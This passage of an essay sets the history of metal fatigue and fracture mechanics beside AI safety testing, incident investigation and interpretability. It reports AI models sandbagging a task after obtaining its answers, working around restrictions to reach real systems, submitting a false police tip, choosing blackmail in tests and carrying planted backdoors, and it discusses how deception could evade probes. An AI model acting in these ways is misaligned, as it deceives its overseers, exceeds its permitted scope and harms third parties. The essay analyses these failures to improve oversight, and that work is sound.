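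These results are good evidence against assuming that every model behaves differently when tested. They are weaker evidence about any particular model, since five of the 25 did have a gap, and the o3 results suggest that a model's sensitivity to graders can grow a great deal within one training run. OpenAI also reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests on its own o3 and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic documented, in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

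Realistic tests reduce the problem most where developers can replay real conversations. They have few real conversations from the situations that worry them most, such as an agent discovering that it could switch off its own monitoring, so they have to invent scenes. These are easy to spot, as the 99.99 per cent figure for the scheming tests shows.

Developers can also check whether a model recognized a test and give the result less weight if it did. The chain of thought sometimes shows this, and linear probes may detect it when the chain of thought does not. So far the probes are rough. At 70 per cent accuracy, a probe rates an ordinary prompt as more test-like than a test prompt in three of every ten pairs, and it may be responding to differences in wording that do not affect the model's answer. A developer could use a probe to find and rewrite the most obvious tests in a collection, but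 not to certify that the model took any single test for real use.

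## What failure investigations can teach

When test results don't match how parts behave in service, as happened with the Comet, an accident may be the first sign that a design rule is wrong. Fatigue engineers have a procedure for learning from such accidents. Investigators keep the broken parts, find where the crack began and work out which loads made it grow. They then try to reproduce the failure in a similar part in a laboratory. If they succeed, designers or regulators change the rule for every part of that kind, including those already in service, which can prevent many similar accidents.

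The first investigators did not have this procedure. Siemens' *History of Fatigue*, a timeline from a company that sells engineering software, calls S-N curves a "direct result" of the investigation into the Versailles accident of 1842. The connection seems looser than that, since Wöhler worked for a Prussian railway and published his first load measurements in 1858. Soon after the accident, Hood and Rankine disagreed about why axles broke. Because Rankine had a large collection of broken axles to choose from, he could see that cracks started at the same shoulder in one axle after another, which a single wreck would not have shown him.

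After the Lufthansa crash of 1927, German engineers began to record gust loads in flight. Engineers already had S-N curves but no good records of how gusts load a wing, and they could fill this gap without learning anything new about metal.

### Reading a fracture surface

A fatigue crack leaves marks that investigators can examine after the part has broken, a practice called fractography. With an electron microscope, they can find where the crack started and which way it grew. They can sometimes count the load cycles too, because in many metals each cycle leaves one line, called a striation. Schijve credits the proof of this to Ryder, who mixed small and large load cycles in a fatigue test and matched the striations on the broken surface to individual cycles.

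Investigators can use the spacing of the lines to date a crack. Suppose that a crack in a wing grew to 9 millimetres before the wing broke, and that the distance between striations widened steadily from 0.1 micrometres at the start to 1 micrometre at the end. If $s(a)$ is the spacing when the crack has length $a$, the number of cycles is

$$N = \int_0^{9{,}000} \frac{da}{s(a)} = \frac{9{,}000}{1-0.1}\,\ln\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 23{,}000,$$

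with all lengths in micrometres. If each flight left one line and the aircraft had made 30,000 flights, the crack was already growing after about 7,000. Investigators would then look for a cause early in the aircraft's life, such as a scratch or a manufacturing flaw, and the airline would know at what age to start checking its other aircraft.

The record has gaps. Some metals show no clear striations, and those left by small loads are hard to see. The count also leaves out the time before the crack existed. But the crack makes the striations directly as it advances, so a clear set is reliable evidence of how it grew.

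Engineers still have to pass on what an investigation teaches. *Fracture-Safe and Fatigue-Reliable Structures* (James, 2014) describes two large rotating shells that should have lasted 20 years but fractured severely within five to seven months. Replacing them would cost about $20 million. Several factors interacted in that case, but James says large welded structures can still fail from causes as simple as poor communication and ignorance of how design details affect fatigue.

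Engineers learned these lessons from fatal accidents. At least 55 people died at Versailles, five at the Dee Bridge and, more than a century after Versailles, 56 in the two Comet crashes. But after each accident, engineers could still study the wreckage, and railways or airlines could still apply what they found.

### A false tip to the police

AI companies have begun to publish investigations of their own. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites. The models ran commands on a server by exploiting a flaw in its software, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says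 the cases it has found had minimal impact, and that most follow a pattern it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

Anthropic found most of the cases in a review, begun in July, of transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. The review started with cybersecurity tests and later included other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company does not say how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or in what share of runs the behaviour appeared. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a failure rate or tell whether the next model is better.

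A separate investigation does give them. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, about a fifth, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

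The best-known case in the October report involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

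Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Of the 81 days between the tip and the notification, 72 passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. Anthropic had a complete record of the event during that time, but nobody had looked at it. An invented tip is harder to notice than a broken axle, which stops the train, because it looks much like any other form on a website.

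Anthropic then suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Like grounding an aircraft, this works whatever the cause, but testing a model offline provides less information about how it will behave online. Anthropic reports that its new tools blocked every case it described when it tested them on those cases. Blocking known cases is necessary, but it is weak evidence that the tools will block cases the company has not seen yet.

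### What the logs revealed

The most thorough published investigation concerns four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed the three incidents it then knew of and described them as closer to operational failures. The models had written in their chains of thought that the outside systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted that explanation at first, but withdrew it in September after a closer study.

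Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that it was dealing with real systems. It showed fresh copies of the model the information that Mythos 5 had received during its incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified signs of the real internet in about 1 per cent of its actions.

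The researchers then restarted the run from chosen points with altered evidence. This resembles breaking a similar part in the laboratory, but it is better in one respect, because an engineer cannot return a broken axle to the moment before it cracked. At one point, when the researchers made the signs that the systems were real clearer, the model said the systems might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent. It still went outside its permitted systems in about 45 per cent of reruns, the same as before, so its stated belief in a simulation seems to have had little to do with what it did. The model always abandoned its original route only when the researchers put an explicit statement in the record that a machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of reruns.

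Another experiment comes close to producing an empirical design rule. The researchers inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope.

| Model turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Even without knowing why the effect fades, an operator can conclude that an instruction at the start of a long task is poor protection. They could repeat the instruction often or, better, enforce the limit with software outside the model. The figures come from one incident with one model, although Anthropic saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

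A transcript is a more complete record of failure than a fracture surface, but it can also be more misleading. It contains every action in order, and researchers can rerun it as often as they like. But the model also produces the chain of thought, the part easiest to read as an explanation, and this may leave out or misstate what caused the behaviour. The chain of thought can also mislead other software. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Anthropic concedes that it should not have made strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

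Reruns have weaknesses too. The simulated responses are imperfect, and a model restarted halfway through a harmful plan may continue it only because it is already under way. Fatigue investigators can often point to where a crack began, and training records should in principle show where a model's tendency came from. But when Anthropic searched its data and models back to the Claude 4 series, it could not identify a single root cause. It found examples of similarly biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on.

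### Whether a fix carries over to the next model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company blamed a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in the company's tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

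OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let behavioural problems block a release. Developers can apply both rules to every later model, even if OpenAI turns out to be wrong about the cause. Braithwaite's stronger cranks worked for a similar reason.

A repair to a model's tendencies is harder to judge. Claude models once chose blackmail in tests built on invented scenarios. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog also mentions substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but it describes AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Good scores on the old tests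 could therefore reflect either a general improvement or a repair that covers little more than blackmail.

The September investigation made a more direct comparison by testing models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate. The improvement is probably real, but 30 per cent is still high. It is also unclear what that rate means, because the newer models did harm only after stating that the scene was simulated, which this time was true.

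Changes outside the model are more likely to keep working after it is replaced, because they do not depend on what it learned in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also looked for similar weaknesses in other recent tests of unreleased models, as an airline would inspect the rest of its fleet after one aircraft failed. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

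### What the law requires companies to report

Outsiders can learn from an incident only if they hear about it. In May 2026, Google's Gemini guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a security test. Bot Mutiny recounts that Google did not disclose this until *The Wall Street Journal* approached the company. Anthropic disclosed its incidents voluntarily, and it has given METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation of the four break-ins. A compulsory inquiry would give the public more assurance than either company's practice does.

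California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
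- a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept deadlines for a first report, such as two days for disrupted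 infrastructure and ten days for a death.

The false murder tip would probably fall outside both laws, since it injured nobody and did not deceive Anthropic. Even if SB 53 had covered it, a report made on the day Anthropic told the police would have met the 15-day deadline, which runs from discovery. Anthropic would have been under no pressure from the law during the 72 days before that. Fatigue engineers want reports of cracks as well as crashes, and rules that focus on deaths and disasters will miss most of the AI equivalents of cracks.

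### Failures that cannot teach

A company may also fail to find an incident in its own records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of runs that had internet access. One of those runs contained the fourth break-in, which happened in January but became known only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

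That is a thorough search, but it depends on the reviewing model recognising misbehaviour. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in these incidents. A model that did conceal its actions would be harder to catch, whereas a hidden crack that keeps growing eventually breaks the part. Developers who learned only from the failures they found would get better at preventing the kinds that models do not hide.

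Other failures would be obvious, but too severe for anyone to apply the lessons. If an AI system killed most people or took lasting control away from them, nobody could change the rules afterwards. Developers have to prevent such a failure the first time, and the only failures they can study beforehand are smaller ones that may share its causes.

In its September study of the break-ins, Anthropic noted that previous reports on its models had described milder forms of the same faults. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to fix prices after earlier calling the practice unethical. But the company's pre-release audit did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the break-ins. An engineer who finds a small crack can estimate how many load cycles remain before the part breaks, though no one can yet estimate how close a model that works around a minor restriction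 is to doing something much worse.

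## What a partial theory of cracks added, and whether interpretability can do the same

Engineers can estimate how long a cracked part will last using fracture mechanics, a theory of crack growth that leaves out most of what happens inside the metal. The theory began with a more ambitious aim. Around 1920 A. A. Griffith, at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, wanted to know why filing or polishing a metal part changed how well it withstood repeated loads. Experimenting on glass, he calculated how much elastic energy it releases as a crack lengthens and compared this with the energy needed to create the new surface. By this reasoning, glass breaks when the stress multiplied by the square root of the crack's length reaches a fixed value. Griffith predicted that value from the stiffness and surface tension of glass, and got a little over half of what he measured. Paris, in *A Brief History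 of the Crack Tip Stress Intensity Factor*, calls this "an astounding result".

The method did not carry over to metal, which stretches permanently around the tip of a crack before it breaks. Egon Orowan noted that in steel this stretching absorbs more than 1,000 times as much energy as the new surface does. Engineers therefore measured each metal's resistance to cracking instead of calculating it from such basic properties. For a crack that runs through a wide sheet, a stress that rises and falls by $\Delta S$ makes Irwin's stress intensity factor $K$, which describes the stress around the crack's tip, rise and fall by

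$$\Delta K = \Delta S\sqrt{\pi a},$$

where $a$ is half the crack's length.

Suo (2014) explains in *Fatigue* that the load affects the crack's tip only through $K$, however complicated the events there may be. A short crack under high stress and a long one under low stress should therefore grow at the same rate in the same metal if $K$ goes through the same cycle in both. This similarity principle lets an engineer measure crack growth in a laboratory sheet and use the result for a wing.

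In 1955 Boeing asked Paul Paris to make sure that its 707 airliner would not fail as the Comet had. He had just finished a master's degree and later admitted that he had known nothing about fracture. When he saw Irwin's equations in 1957, he guessed that the swing in $K$ would determine how fast a fatigue crack grows. By 1959 he and his colleagues had data on two aluminium alloys from three independent sources. The specimens were 1.8 to 12 inches wide and the highest stresses ranged from 6,000 to 30,000 pounds per square inch, yet the growth rates for each alloy fell along a single curve.

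Three leading journals rejected the paper. Their reviewers argued that $K$ comes from the theory of elastic metal, whereas permanent deformation dominates fatigue. But the deformed region is usually so small that the elastic stress around it controls what happens inside. The paper appeared in January 1961 in the alumni newsletter of the University of Washington's engineering college, according to the university's *Paris's Law celebrates 60 years* (2021).

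Engineers now call the resulting relation, $da/dN = C(\Delta K)^m$, Paris' law. It is a curve fitted to data. In *A Critical Analysis of Crack Propagation Laws*, Paris and Erdogan compared five laws of crack growth, including an earlier one of Paris's own, and found that all five could agree with the same small set of measurements even though they contradicted one another. They proposed a new empirical law that fitted many specimens, with crack growth rates spanning many powers of ten.

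### How a crack's length sets an inspection schedule

To find how many load cycles a crack needs to grow from a starting size $a_0$ to the size $a_c$ at which the part breaks, an engineer adds up the cycles for each small increase in length. If $m$ is 4, a representative value for metals, the sum is

$$N = \int_{a_0}^{a_c}\frac{da}{C(\Delta S\sqrt{\pi a})^4} = \frac{1}{C\pi^2(\Delta S)^4}\left(\frac{1}{a_0}-\frac{1}{a_c}\right).$$

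Suppose that $C$ is $10^{-11}$ (with lengths in metres and stresses in megapascals), that the stress swings by 100 MPa in each cycle and that the part breaks when $a$ reaches 25 millimetres. The fraction in front of the brackets is then about 101. A crack that starts at 1 millimetre needs

$$101.3 \times (1{,}000 - 40) \approx 97{,}000 \text{ cycles}$$

to break the part, while one that starts at 5 millimetres needs only about 16,000.

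An inspector who can find 1-millimetre cracks therefore has about six times as long to catch one as an inspector who can find cracks only once they reach 5 millimetres. The US Air Force's standard for aircraft structural safety, *MIL-STD-1530C*, requires repeat inspections at intervals of no more than half the time a crack takes to grow from the smallest detectable size to the critical size.

| Smallest detectable $a$ | Cycles until the part breaks | Longest interval between inspections |
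|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 97,000 | 49,000 |
| 2 mm | 47,000 | 23,000 |
| 5 mm | 16,000 | 8,100 |
| 10 mm | 6,100 | 3,000 |

The critical size matters much less. If the part could tolerate a crack of 50 millimetres instead of 25, a crack starting at 1 millimetre would take only 2 per cent longer to break it, because a crack that large is already growing fast. Engineers can therefore set a sensible inspection schedule with only a rough idea of the critical size, as long as they can find small cracks and know how fast they grow.

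The formula also explains part of what Wöhler and Basquin had measured. If every specimen starts with a flaw of the same size, and the critical size is much larger, then $(\Delta S)^4N$ is constant, which is Basquin's relation with $k$ equal to 4. But the constant depends on the size of the initial flaw. Suo warns that an S-N curve can be dangerous to use without knowing that size, because a part with a bigger flaw will break much sooner than the curve predicts.

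### The F-111 and the end of reliance on calculated life

The US Air Force learned this from the F-111, a fighter-bomber with wings that swing backwards for high speed. After several B-47 bombers broke up in 1958, the Air Force had begun to give each type of aircraft a safe life. It put a test structure through simulated flights until it failed or had lasted long enough, then divided the simulated hours by a scatter factor, usually 4. Lincoln (2000), in *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements*, reports that early F-111 test articles failed and that the manufacturer modified the design each time. A new wing box, the structure that joins the wings, then reached 16,000 simulated hours. Because the test loads were harsher than those expected in service, the Air Force judged this enough for a life of 6,000 hours.

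On 22 December 1969 an F-111 lost its left wing while pulling up from a rocket-firing run in Nevada, and both crew members died. The aircraft had flown for about 100 hours. A fatigue crack had grown from a manufacturing flaw in the steel fitting that held the wing's pivot. The manufacturer had inspected such parts in three ways, but all three missed the flaw. The magnetic field was too weak in a part that large and oddly shaped, the flaw lay at the wrong angle for ultrasound, and it was probably too tightly closed to show on an X-ray.

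A scatter factor of 4 covers the ordinary variation among sound parts. The flawed fitting was a different kind of part, and the test article gave no information about it. A factor large enough to have saved this aircraft would have grounded every F-111 almost immediately.

To return the fleet to service, the Air Force used a test that set a limit on the size of any crack without requiring anyone to see it. Engineers cooled each aircraft to −40°C and loaded its wings as heavily as its design allowed. Steel is more brittle when cold. If $K_c$ is the stress intensity at which it breaks, then

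$$a_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{K_c}{S}\right)^2,$$

so a 30 per cent drop in $K_c$ halves the size of crack that the steel can tolerate. An aircraft that survived the cold test could not contain a crack big enough to break it at normal temperatures, and engineers could calculate how many hours the largest possible remaining crack would take to become dangerous. They tested 340 aircraft by February 1972 and repeated the test after about 1,500 flight hours. Over the years 11 aircraft suffered major failures in the test. According to Lincoln, every one of them would otherwise have failed in service sooner than the earlier fatigue tests had promised.

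WashU's *Paul C. Paris, pioneer of fracture mechanics, honored for his work* credits the crash with ending the industry's indifference to Paris's ideas. But Lincoln, who worked for the Air Force, says it was already considering fracture mechanics and would probably have dismissed the F-111's flaw as a one-off if other aircraft had not been cracking too. An advisory board set up for the investigation recommended a new approach for all future aircraft. The Air Force officially adopted it in September 1972 and issued detailed requirements in 1974, according to AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design*, a guide to the Air Force's methods. Paris writes that the FAA soon required similar analysis for airliners.

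Under this approach, called *damage tolerance*, engineers assume that every critical place in a new aircraft already contains a crack. Lincoln gives the usual starting size as 1.27 millimetres, and a crack of that size must take at least two service lifetimes to become dangerous. After each inspection, engineers assume that the aircraft still contains the largest crack the inspectors could have missed, and they use that size to calculate when the next inspection is due, as AFGROW's handbook explains. The size comes from trials of the inspection method, which must find such cracks at least 90 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence. If inspectors leave the bolts and rivets in place, engineers following AFGROW's guidelines typically assume a flaw of 6.35 millimetres (0.25 inches) at a hole, five times the usual starting size.

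### How little theory this required

Fracture mechanics gave engineers something to measure in each aircraft, whereas an S-N curve described only the average behaviour of a type. But it gave them no microscopic theory. Suo tells his students that nobody can predict fatigue from first principles, and that most descriptions of its mechanisms are too vague to be much use. Engineers still measure $C$ and $m$ for each alloy. Fracture mechanics helped because inspectors could measure an internal quantity and engineers had a measured curve of how fast it grows.

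The method still has gaps. In 2022, a major aerospace company asked four organizations to predict how a crack would grow. Scientific American's *How the Math of Cracks Can Make Planes, Bridges and Dams Safer* reports that three of them predicted much slower growth than the experiment showed, which made the part look safer than it was. Wrong predictions in such exercises often come from a poor assumption about the part, not an error in the software.

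Many small cracks can also be more dangerous than one large one. After the Comet, designers relied increasingly on *fail-safe* structures. James explains that in these structures, other members take up the load if one breaks. The Air Force found that small cracks could defeat this design in the KC-135, a tanker. If one piece of the wing's skin broke, the stress rose sharply at about twenty nearby fastener holes, and a 1-millimetre crack at one of them could leave the wing too weak for its design loads. Engineers who took apart old wings found so many cracks that the Air Force replaced the lower wing skins after 8,000 to 9,000 flight hours instead of the planned 13,000.

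Inspectors can easily miss cracks of that size. MIL-STD-1530C therefore treats inspection as insufficient once such widespread cracking begins, and the FAA's *AC 25.571-1D* does not let airliner manufacturers rely on inspection alone. The same guidance allows a fixed safe life for parts such as landing gear, where damage tolerance may be impracticable. So even in aviation, measuring cracks has supplemented lifetimes set by testing but has not replaced them.

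### What could play the part of crack length in a model

Crack length is useful because inspectors can measure it without harming the part, it changes well before the part breaks, and engineers know roughly what length is dangerous. A safety measurement inside an AI model would need all three properties.

The first is easy for a developer. As a model processes text, its network calculates long lists of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, which a developer can record without disturbing the model. It is harder to know which activations matter. Inspectors look for cracks, which people could recognize long before they could explain them, but nobody knows in advance what a tendency to deceive looks like as a list of numbers.

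A linear probe, which researchers also use to study evaluation awareness, learns this from examples. Suppose that researchers have a thousand honest answers and a thousand deceptive ones from the same model. They record the activations $h$ at one layer of the network for each answer, then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score

$$w \cdot h + b$$

is high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones. Calculating the score takes so little computing power that a developer can do it for every answer the model gives. But the probe shows only that the activations contain information about deception, and the model may not be using it.

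In *activation patching*, researchers change a model's activations to find out which ones affect its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reveals an administrator's password whenever a prompt starts with a secret trigger. Researchers first run the prompt normally and save the activations. They then add noise to the input until the model no longer gives the password, and rerun the noisy input, restoring the saved activations at a different layer each time. If restoring one layer brings the password back, that layer carries information the model needs to reveal it. This gives causal evidence, but only about prompts like the ones the researchers tried.

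Both methods require someone to decide what to look for. *Sparse autoencoders* were supposed to help with dangers that nobody has named. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, because the network represents more features than it has units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a large dictionary of patterns $d_i$:

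$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Training forces nearly all the amounts $f_i$ to be zero for any given text, so that each pattern may represent one recognizable thing. Researchers or another AI model then read the texts in which a pattern is active and label it. Autoencoders have extracted millions of these patterns from large models. If one represented concealing something from the user, a developer could monitor it much as an inspector monitors a bolt hole.

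### What the tools have found

Probes have produced some of the best results. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports on probes used to distinguish strategically deceptive answers from honest ones in scenarios where a model had something to conceal. The probes scored a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one 96 to 99.9 per cent of the time (an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999). At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest answers, they caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive ones.

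These figures are impressive, but deception is presumably much rarer in real use than in such a test. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, the probe would catch 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one in a hundred flagged answers would be deceptive. A developer could still use the probe to choose which answers to examine more closely, but its flags would be a poor reason to shut a model down.

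The alarm level also differs from a critical crack length because researchers set it where false alarms become tolerable, whereas the part breaks at 25 millimetres. No known curve relates a probe's score to how much harm will follow or how much longer a model can run safely.

Seth and Sankarapu also describe a blind auditing game in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team that was denied access to data. This is evidence that access to more than a model's answers can help auditors find something they have not been told to look for. However, the comparison does not isolate the value of the tools, because the losing team also lacked data. An auditor can sometimes find a strange objective by reading the model's training data, without looking at activations. A fairer test would give every team the same data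 and only some of them the tools.

Sparse autoencoders have been more disappointing. Several studies cited by Seth and Sankarapu found that they did worse than linear probes at practical tasks, and one found them worse than random baselines. Steering a model by turning up one of their patterns proved fragile. Because probes are much simpler, these results undermined the main practical case for the autoencoders, although a probe cannot find a danger that nobody has thought to label.

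Partly in response, researchers at Google DeepMind moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to *pragmatic interpretability*. Barez and colleagues define this as prioritizing methods that help with a safety task now, such as monitoring or steering a model, without requiring full understanding of its internal mechanisms. Others still aim for a complete causal account, and Seth and Sankarapu count Anthropic as an exception to the shift.

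The pragmatic researchers are making roughly the same choice as Irwin and Paris, who ignored the atoms and looked for a quantity that engineers could use. The history of fatigue supports this choice but does not guarantee that it will work. Irwin derived $K$ from well-tested equations for elastic solids, and it applies to cracks of many shapes. A probe's weights come from one set of examples and one model, and researchers have no comparable equations for working out where else the probe should apply.

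Barez and colleagues' review of interpretability methods up to mid-2026 finds that many researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but hardly anyone has tested this. In one comparison, current tools for reading activations gave AI agents that audit other models no clear advantage over questioning the model and studying its answers. The more detailed methods also require a lot of computing power. Training one kind of tool for tracing computations through a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on graphics chips, and the leading models are far larger.

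Even a thorough explanation may not last. In 2023, researchers published an account of how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, an abstract version of combining rotations. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader one. Paris and Erdogan had found the same problem with crack-growth laws, and they overcame it with measurements from many specimens. Interpretability researchers have no agreed set of measurements for comparing their explanations, a lack that Barez and colleagues consider one of the field's most pressing problems.

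Researchers also cannot yet say how large a fault their methods could miss. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report what they examined, for example that they found no mechanism for deception among the tenth of a network's connections that mattered most by some measure. This is more honest than reporting that the network has no such mechanism, but it leaves unknown what the other nine-tenths can do. By contrast, the inspector in the example knows that a missed 1-millimetre crack would stay harmless for tens of thousands of cycles.

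### Whether a probe measures the cause

A probe may respond to something that merely accompanies the behaviour. If the deceptive answers in its training examples are longer or more apologetic than the honest ones, the probe may learn to detect length or apology. It will then miss a brief, confident lie.

Researchers can test whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behavior or only correlates with it by intervening on that direction. When Angell and colleagues partly removed the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, the model refused less often, so that direction does affect refusals. A probe for deception would need similar evidence before anyone could treat its score as measuring a cause of deceptive behavior.

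A by-product can still be a useful warning. The warming of Moore and Kommers's steel specimens did not break them, but it helped confirm their fatigue limit. The reviewers who rejected Paris's paper made a related mistake by dismissing $K$ for leaving out the permanent deformation at the crack's tip, even though $K$ predicted growth rates in specimens of very different sizes.

A warning is reliable only if the relation behind it holds in new conditions, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Steering vectors*, which researchers find in a similar way to probes and add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, often work less well on tasks slightly different from those used to make them. Barez and colleagues point out that when steering vectors fail, the model keeps answering and nobody receives an error message. A developer who relied on a probe would have to keep checking it against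 new cases with known answers, as aircraft inspectors test their methods on specimens with known cracks.

### Whether training would defeat the measurement

Training can change a model in response to a probe, whereas metal does not change in response to inspection. If a developer rewards a model for low scores on a deception probe, training may lower the scores by reducing the deception or only by changing how the network represents it. Barez and colleagues warn that a capable model might learn to spread a computation across many components or mix it with other computations, so that existing tools no longer detect it.

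The obvious precaution is to use probes only for testing, not for training. This removes the direct pressure, but a developer can still weaken a probe by using it to choose between models. Suppose a company retrains a model whenever its probe detects deception. Of every ten retrained versions, one is honest, eight are deceptive in a way the probe detects, and one is deceptive in a way it misses. The probe catches eight of the nine deceptive versions, but the company keeps retraining until a version passes, and half of the versions that pass are deceptive.

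The company could hold back a second probe, built from different examples, and use it only once, on the version it intends to release. This would help if the two probes tended to miss different things. The company could also try to find out why the first version was deceptive before training another. Engineers took this approach with each F-111 that failed the cold test. They treated the failure as if it had happened in flight, inspected the whole fleet for the same defect, and modified the aircraft where necessary.

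### Whether failures grow slowly enough to catch

Damage tolerance works because cracks usually take thousands of cycles to become dangerous. A deployed model's parameters normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, so a flaw in the model may not grow as a crack does. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Further safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The model would have passed any number of tests with 2023 prompts and begun to fail on the first 2024 prompt, with no gradual decline in between.

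A probe nevertheless predicted almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99, whether the hidden behaviour was about to be triggered. Because the probe can run before anyone sees the model's answer, it could serve as an alarm even where it could not support an inspection schedule. This is an advantage over behavioural tests, although the researchers knew the behaviour was there because they had planted it.

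Some tendencies do develop gradually. Reward-seeking grew during the training of OpenAI's o3, and in Anthropic's reruns of a break-in, a reminder to stay within the permitted systems lost much of its effect within three turns. Researchers measured both trends from behaviour. If a probe could track them in a model's internal activations, a developer could take readings at intervals during training or a long agent task and learn how fast the danger grows. That would be the closest equivalent of Paris' law, but the pattern of growth would have to hold across many models before anyone could base an inspection schedule on it.

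Other changes happen too fast for this. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of models that reason at length before answering. A probe showed that the models' internal tendency to refuse a request dropped abruptly partway through the reasoning. A developer who measured this tendency only at the start would have seen nothing wrong, so the probe would have to run throughout.

Metals can fail this quickly too. In the late 1960s a Boeing engineer tested a titanium alloy that was a candidate for submarines and for an American supersonic airliner. In salt water, a crack in the alloy did not grow under a steady load as long as $K$ stayed below a threshold. That threshold was less than a fifth of the value that would break the metal outright in ordinary conditions. Just above the threshold, the crack grew by more than an inch an hour, too fast for any inspection schedule. Engineers could use the alloy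 only where they could keep $K$ below the threshold or keep the salt water out. A developer whose model can turn dangerous within a single answer has to rely on similar limits, such as withholding tools that the model could use to do serious harm.

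## Which safety claims behavioural tests can support

How much a developer needs to measure inside a model depends on what the developer wants to claim about it. The argument for doing without such measurements has three premises:

1. Engineers made metal parts reliable before anyone could explain fatigue by what happens inside the metal.
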